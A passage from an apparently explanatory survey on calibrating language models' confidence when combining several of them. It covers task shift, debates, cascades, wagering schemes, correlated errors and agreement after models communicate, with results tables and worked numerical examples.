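| Method | Memory, in answers | After HumanEval | No history |
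|---|---|---|---|
| MARGIN | About 25 per band | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Platt scaling, adjusted after each answer | No fixed length | 0.153 | 0.093 |
| Accuracy per bin, older answers fading | About 50 per bin | 0.281 | 0.137 |
| Accuracy per bin | 200 | 0.411 | 0.051 |
| Accuracy over all confidence levels | 200 | 0.435 | 0.043 |
| Confidence multiplied by accuracy / average confidence | 200 | 0.414 | 0.041 |

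MARGIN had the lowest error after the change of tasks. Without history, it did worse than four of the five other methods, and its small lead over the fifth was within the margin of error.

Memory length probably explains most of this pattern. BigCodeBench had only 144 tasks, so a memory of 200 answers still contained old HumanEval results at the end. When Armstrong slowed MARGIN's updates to give it a memory of about 200 answers, its error after the switch to BigCodeBench rose to 0.47. So the other methods might have done much better with shorter memories.

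Without history, MARGIN starts from raw confidence and corrects it slowly, with 36% of the starting error remaining after 25 answers. The three methods with a memory of 200 answers stop relying on raw confidence as soon as they have one relevant outcome. A long memory and a quick start work better for a steady stream of similar questions, while a short memory works better when difficulty changes suddenly.

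The comparisons also assume that someone checks every model's answer. In practice, a system may learn only whether the answer it chose was right. Armstrong simulated this by updating only the model with the highest corrected confidence on each task. With this limited feedback, MARGIN's ECE on BigCodeBench rose from 0.130 to 0.465 when BigCodeBench followed HumanEval, and from 0.119 to 0.418 when it followed MBPP. When the tasks changed from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.091.

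Each outcome then updates the correction for only one of nine models, so the others keep corrections learned on easier tasks. The program also tends to select models with outdated corrections, because their corrected confidence is still high. Occasionally checking the other models' answers might reduce this problem, although Armstrong didn't test it.

### Debates with calibrated confidence

Calibration brought smaller gains in debates, where models see each other's arguments before answering again. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Their system, ConfMAD, shows each model the other's reasoning, answer and confidence. After the initial answers and two rounds of debate, it returns the answer with the higher confidence.

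The researchers fitted each model's calibration function to initial answers to separate questions. They tested each pair of models on four sets of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge questions. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight combinations of model pair and question set.

| Confidence shown in the debate | Probability of the answer's tokens | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
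| None | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Raw | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| After histogram binning | 75.1% | 74.1% |
| After temperature scaling | 75.7% | Not tested |
| After Platt scaling | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Platt scaling improved on raw confidence by 1.6 points for token probabilities and 1.2 points for stated confidence, helping in six of the eight combinations for each signal. Histogram binning of stated confidence lowered accuracy in seven of eight, so a poor calibration function can be worse than none. For stated confidence, about two thirds of the total gain over a debate without confidence came from showing the raw numbers. Part of that gain may come from how the final answer was chosen, since debates without confidence settled disagreements at random.

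Calibration had its clearest effect on which model was more confident when the two disagreed. In debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, the correct model had the higher raw token probability in 61% of initial disagreements with unequal confidence. After one round of debate, this share fell to 27%. With temperature scaling, it was 68% initially and 59% after one round.

Calibration also broke many ties between confidence scores, because each model has its own calibration function and two models with the same raw score can get different corrected scores. In the initial round, the number of disagreements in which the models had unequal confidence rose from 212 to 338 with temperature scaling and to 394 with Platt scaling.

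Debate still didn't always beat the better model. On one set of arithmetic problems, Phi-4 alone got 76.0% right, and the best debate got 74.8%.

### Passing questions to a larger model

A cascade saves computation by asking a small model first and calling a larger one only for some questions. Calibration matters when the system compares the two models' confidence, but makes no difference if it only compares the small model's confidence with a threshold.

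*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* tests a cascade of this kind with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. It sorts calibration questions into bins by the small model's confidence, then calculates how much higher the large model's average confidence is in each bin. The cascade keeps the small model's answers in the bins where this difference is smallest. An invented example shows why raw confidence can pick the wrong bins.

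| Bin | Small model: raw confidence, accuracy | Large model: raw confidence, accuracy | Raw difference | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 0.90, 50% | 0.92, 80% | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Higher confidence | 0.95, 85% | 0.99, 90% | 0.04 | 0.05 |

If the budget allows the large model to answer half the questions, routing by raw confidence would send the higher bin to the large model, for an overall accuracy of 70%, while routing by calibrated confidence would send it the lower bin, for an overall accuracy of 82.5%.

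Calibrated routing beat raw routing on all five language datasets in the study, which covered programming, mathematics, science and general knowledge. Calibration made little difference on an image dataset, because the small model was already well calibrated. The choice of calibration function hardly mattered. The researchers measured the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that a cascade recovers, averaged over all budgets. Random routing recovers 0.50, while histogram binning, temperature scaling and Platt scaling all recovered 0.70 on MMLU and between 0.75 and 0.76 on GSM8K.

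However, the labelled questions used for calibration also give each model's accuracy in each bin. A router could use those accuracies directly and ignore the large model's confidence. The study shows that calibrated confidence is better than raw confidence, but it doesn't include this simpler router, so it doesn't show that the system needs calibrated confidence.

### Wagers as weights

A system can also ask each model how much weight its prediction should have. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a method called WALLA in which every model reports its probabilities and places a wager w. The combined forecast is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by their wagers. After the outcome, each model receives

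payout = w × (its own score − the other models' average score − k × w)

The score is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, and k is a constant. If a model's expected advantage over the others is A points, its expected payout from a wager w is wA − kw². This is highest at w = A/(2k), so the best wager is proportional to A, or zero if A is negative. Reporting the model's true probabilities is best for any positive wager, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule and the other models' scores don't depend on this model's report.

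The researchers left the language models unchanged and trained a small network for each model to set that model's wager from its internal state. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialized in medicine. On the PubMedQA questions, they gave a relevant research abstract to one model chosen at random, and in the harder setup they also gave an irrelevant abstract to another. The calibrated version uses a temperature predicted for each input.

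| Questions | Best single model | Weighted by raw confidence | WALLA | WALLA, calibrated | ECE, WALLA | ECE, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 79.8% | 74.4% | 81.2% | 82.5% | 0.076 | 0.106 |
| MMLU | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 0.033 | 0.082 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.4% | 89.2% | 89.9% | 89.6% | 0.062 | 0.086 |
| PubMedQA, one relevant abstract | – | 77.3% | 82.1% | 86.2% | 0.116 | 0.111 |
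| PubMedQA, relevant and irrelevant | – | 71.4% | 81.2% | 87.2% | 0.119 | 0.119 |

Weighting by raw confidence worked particularly badly on MedMCQA's medical questions. Gemma-2-9B answered only 62.9% of them correctly and had an ECE of 0.253, so this weighting gave it far too much influence. Calibration improved WALLA's accuracy in four of the five tests, by up to six points.

In three of the five tests, calibrating the individual models made the combined forecast less well calibrated. A likely reason is that averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident. If the original models were overconfident, their overconfidence would have partly offset this before calibration removed it. Combining the uncalibrated forecasts by a weighted average of log-probabilities lowered the ECE to between 0.02 and 0.08 in all five tests.

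### Why calibrated models can form a miscalibrated group

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that combining perfectly calibrated classifiers generally doesn't give a calibrated result. Suppose ten identical copies of a model all give the same answer with a calibrated confidence of 0.75. Adding their log-odds gives a confidence of 0.99998, but the group is right only 75% of the time. Each copy is perfectly calibrated, so checking the models one at a time would not reveal the problem.

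In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) measured this effect in 30 combinations of a dataset and a pair of open models. They applied beta calibration to each model's confidence, then let the two models debate for one round. A model's new answer replaced its old one only if the log-odds of its confidence rose by more than a fitted threshold. If the models' final answers agreed, the system added their log-odds. If they differed, it chose the more confident answer and subtracted the other answer's log-odds.

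The combined confidence was too high even though its inputs were calibrated. The researchers therefore multiplied the combined log-odds by a weight w, fitted on a separate set of questions. The median w was 0.65, and w was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases. At the median weight, two models that agree with 0.75 confidence each would have a combined confidence of 0.81 instead of 0.90. This corresponds to two models that share 70% of their evidence in the earlier calculation.

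Multiplying by w is temperature scaling with T = 1/w, applied to the group's confidence instead of each model's. It cut the average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 for sequence probability and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence, without changing any answers. In an ordinary debate, the confidence of the better model alone had a lower ECE, averaging 0.029 for sequence probability. But the combined confidence ranked answers better and usually had a lower Brier score after temperature scaling. Accuracy changed little, with F1 scores ranging from 0.9 points lower to 3.4 points higher than those of the better model working alone.

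The paper's ablation suggests that most of the benefit came from adding log-odds, although the paper describes the debate step as important too. Combining the models' original answers, with no debate, gave nearly the same results. With sequence probability, the median difference in the temperature-scaled Brier score was zero. All the combining methods used beta calibration, so the study doesn't show how much that step contributed.

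### When correlated errors change the answer

Giving every model the same weight can correct the group's confidence but not its choice of answer. Suppose A answers no with a calibrated confidence of 0.8, while B and C both answer yes with 0.7. If their errors are independent, the odds of yes are 7/3 × 7/3 × 1/4 = 1.36, or a probability of 0.58. If C is a copy of B, it adds no information, and the odds fall to 7/3 × 1/4 = 0.58, or a probability of 0.37, so the better answer is no.

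*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a result by Balasubramanian and colleagues that correlated errors can reverse the best answer in this way. Calibrating each model separately cannot prevent this, because the problem is the correlation between the models' errors. The weights have to be fitted to all the models' answers together. In this example, B and C should each have half of A's weight.

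Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Shared wrong answers also weaken the evidence from agreement. Suppose two models choose the same one of four options with calibrated confidences of 0.6 and 0.5. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, the answer would have an 82% chance of being right. If the models always picked the same wrong option when both were wrong, the chance would be only 60%.

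### How many independent models are there?

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimated how much independent information a group of models contains. If N models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent models is

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The same expression gave the slope for averages of calibrated forecasts, because the slope and the effective number both come from the variance of an average. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so extra models eventually add almost nothing.

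The researchers had copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade on TruthfulQA questions that each had one right and one wrong answer. They also measured error correlations between four families of small models.

| Group of ten | Error correlation | Effective number | Limit with more models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 copies.

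The effective number gives only a rough idea of how much to discount agreement, because the formula describes the variance of errors and not the probability that an agreed answer is right. If ten models give the same answer with a calibrated confidence of 0.75, counting them as 1.4 models gives a combined confidence of 0.82, and counting them as 2.2 gives 0.92. The correlations may be lower on other questions, since TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions that many models could have learned from the same texts.

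Training can increase the correlation. Tulu 3 is an open model with published versions from each training stage. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion.

Groups of models can still make better decisions than their best member. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combines several models using weights learned from their unlabelled answers. The group was right 76.9% of the time, two percentage points more than its best member, but its average confidence was 99.1%. The weights worked for choosing answers, but the group's confidence needed recalibration before anyone could use it to decide which answers to check.

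Singer, Arab and colleagues (*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, 2026) found the same kind of problem with majority votes and more elaborate voting methods, in 39 sets of human judgements and in groups of language models. To correct it, they mix the results of several voting methods and then apply temperature scaling to the mixture. Like the weight w, this temperature is fitted to the group's final confidence, so it can account for errors that the members share.

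### Agreement after models communicate

Models that communicate can come to agree without adding evidence. Suppose model A answers yes with a calibrated confidence of 0.75 and model B answers no with 0.60. Adding their log-odds gives a 67% chance of yes. If B then reads A's argument, switches to yes and also states 0.75, the same rule gives 90%. Unless B checked the argument or contributed something new, the increase comes from counting A's evidence twice and dropping B's original answer.

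Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, show that the same share of votes can indicate reliable agreement in one communication network and overconfidence in another. Their method measures how strongly the models depend on each other after communicating, compares this with an estimate for a matching group that didn't communicate, and adjusts the confidence for the difference. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than other methods on five benchmarks, but its ECE was only competitive with theirs. Using the adjusted confidence to choose a network for each question also worked better than using the best fixed network for all of them.

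A simpler precaution is to save each model's answer and confidence before any discussion. In experiments by Elahi and colleagues, those original answers alone produced almost all of the benefit of combining two models.
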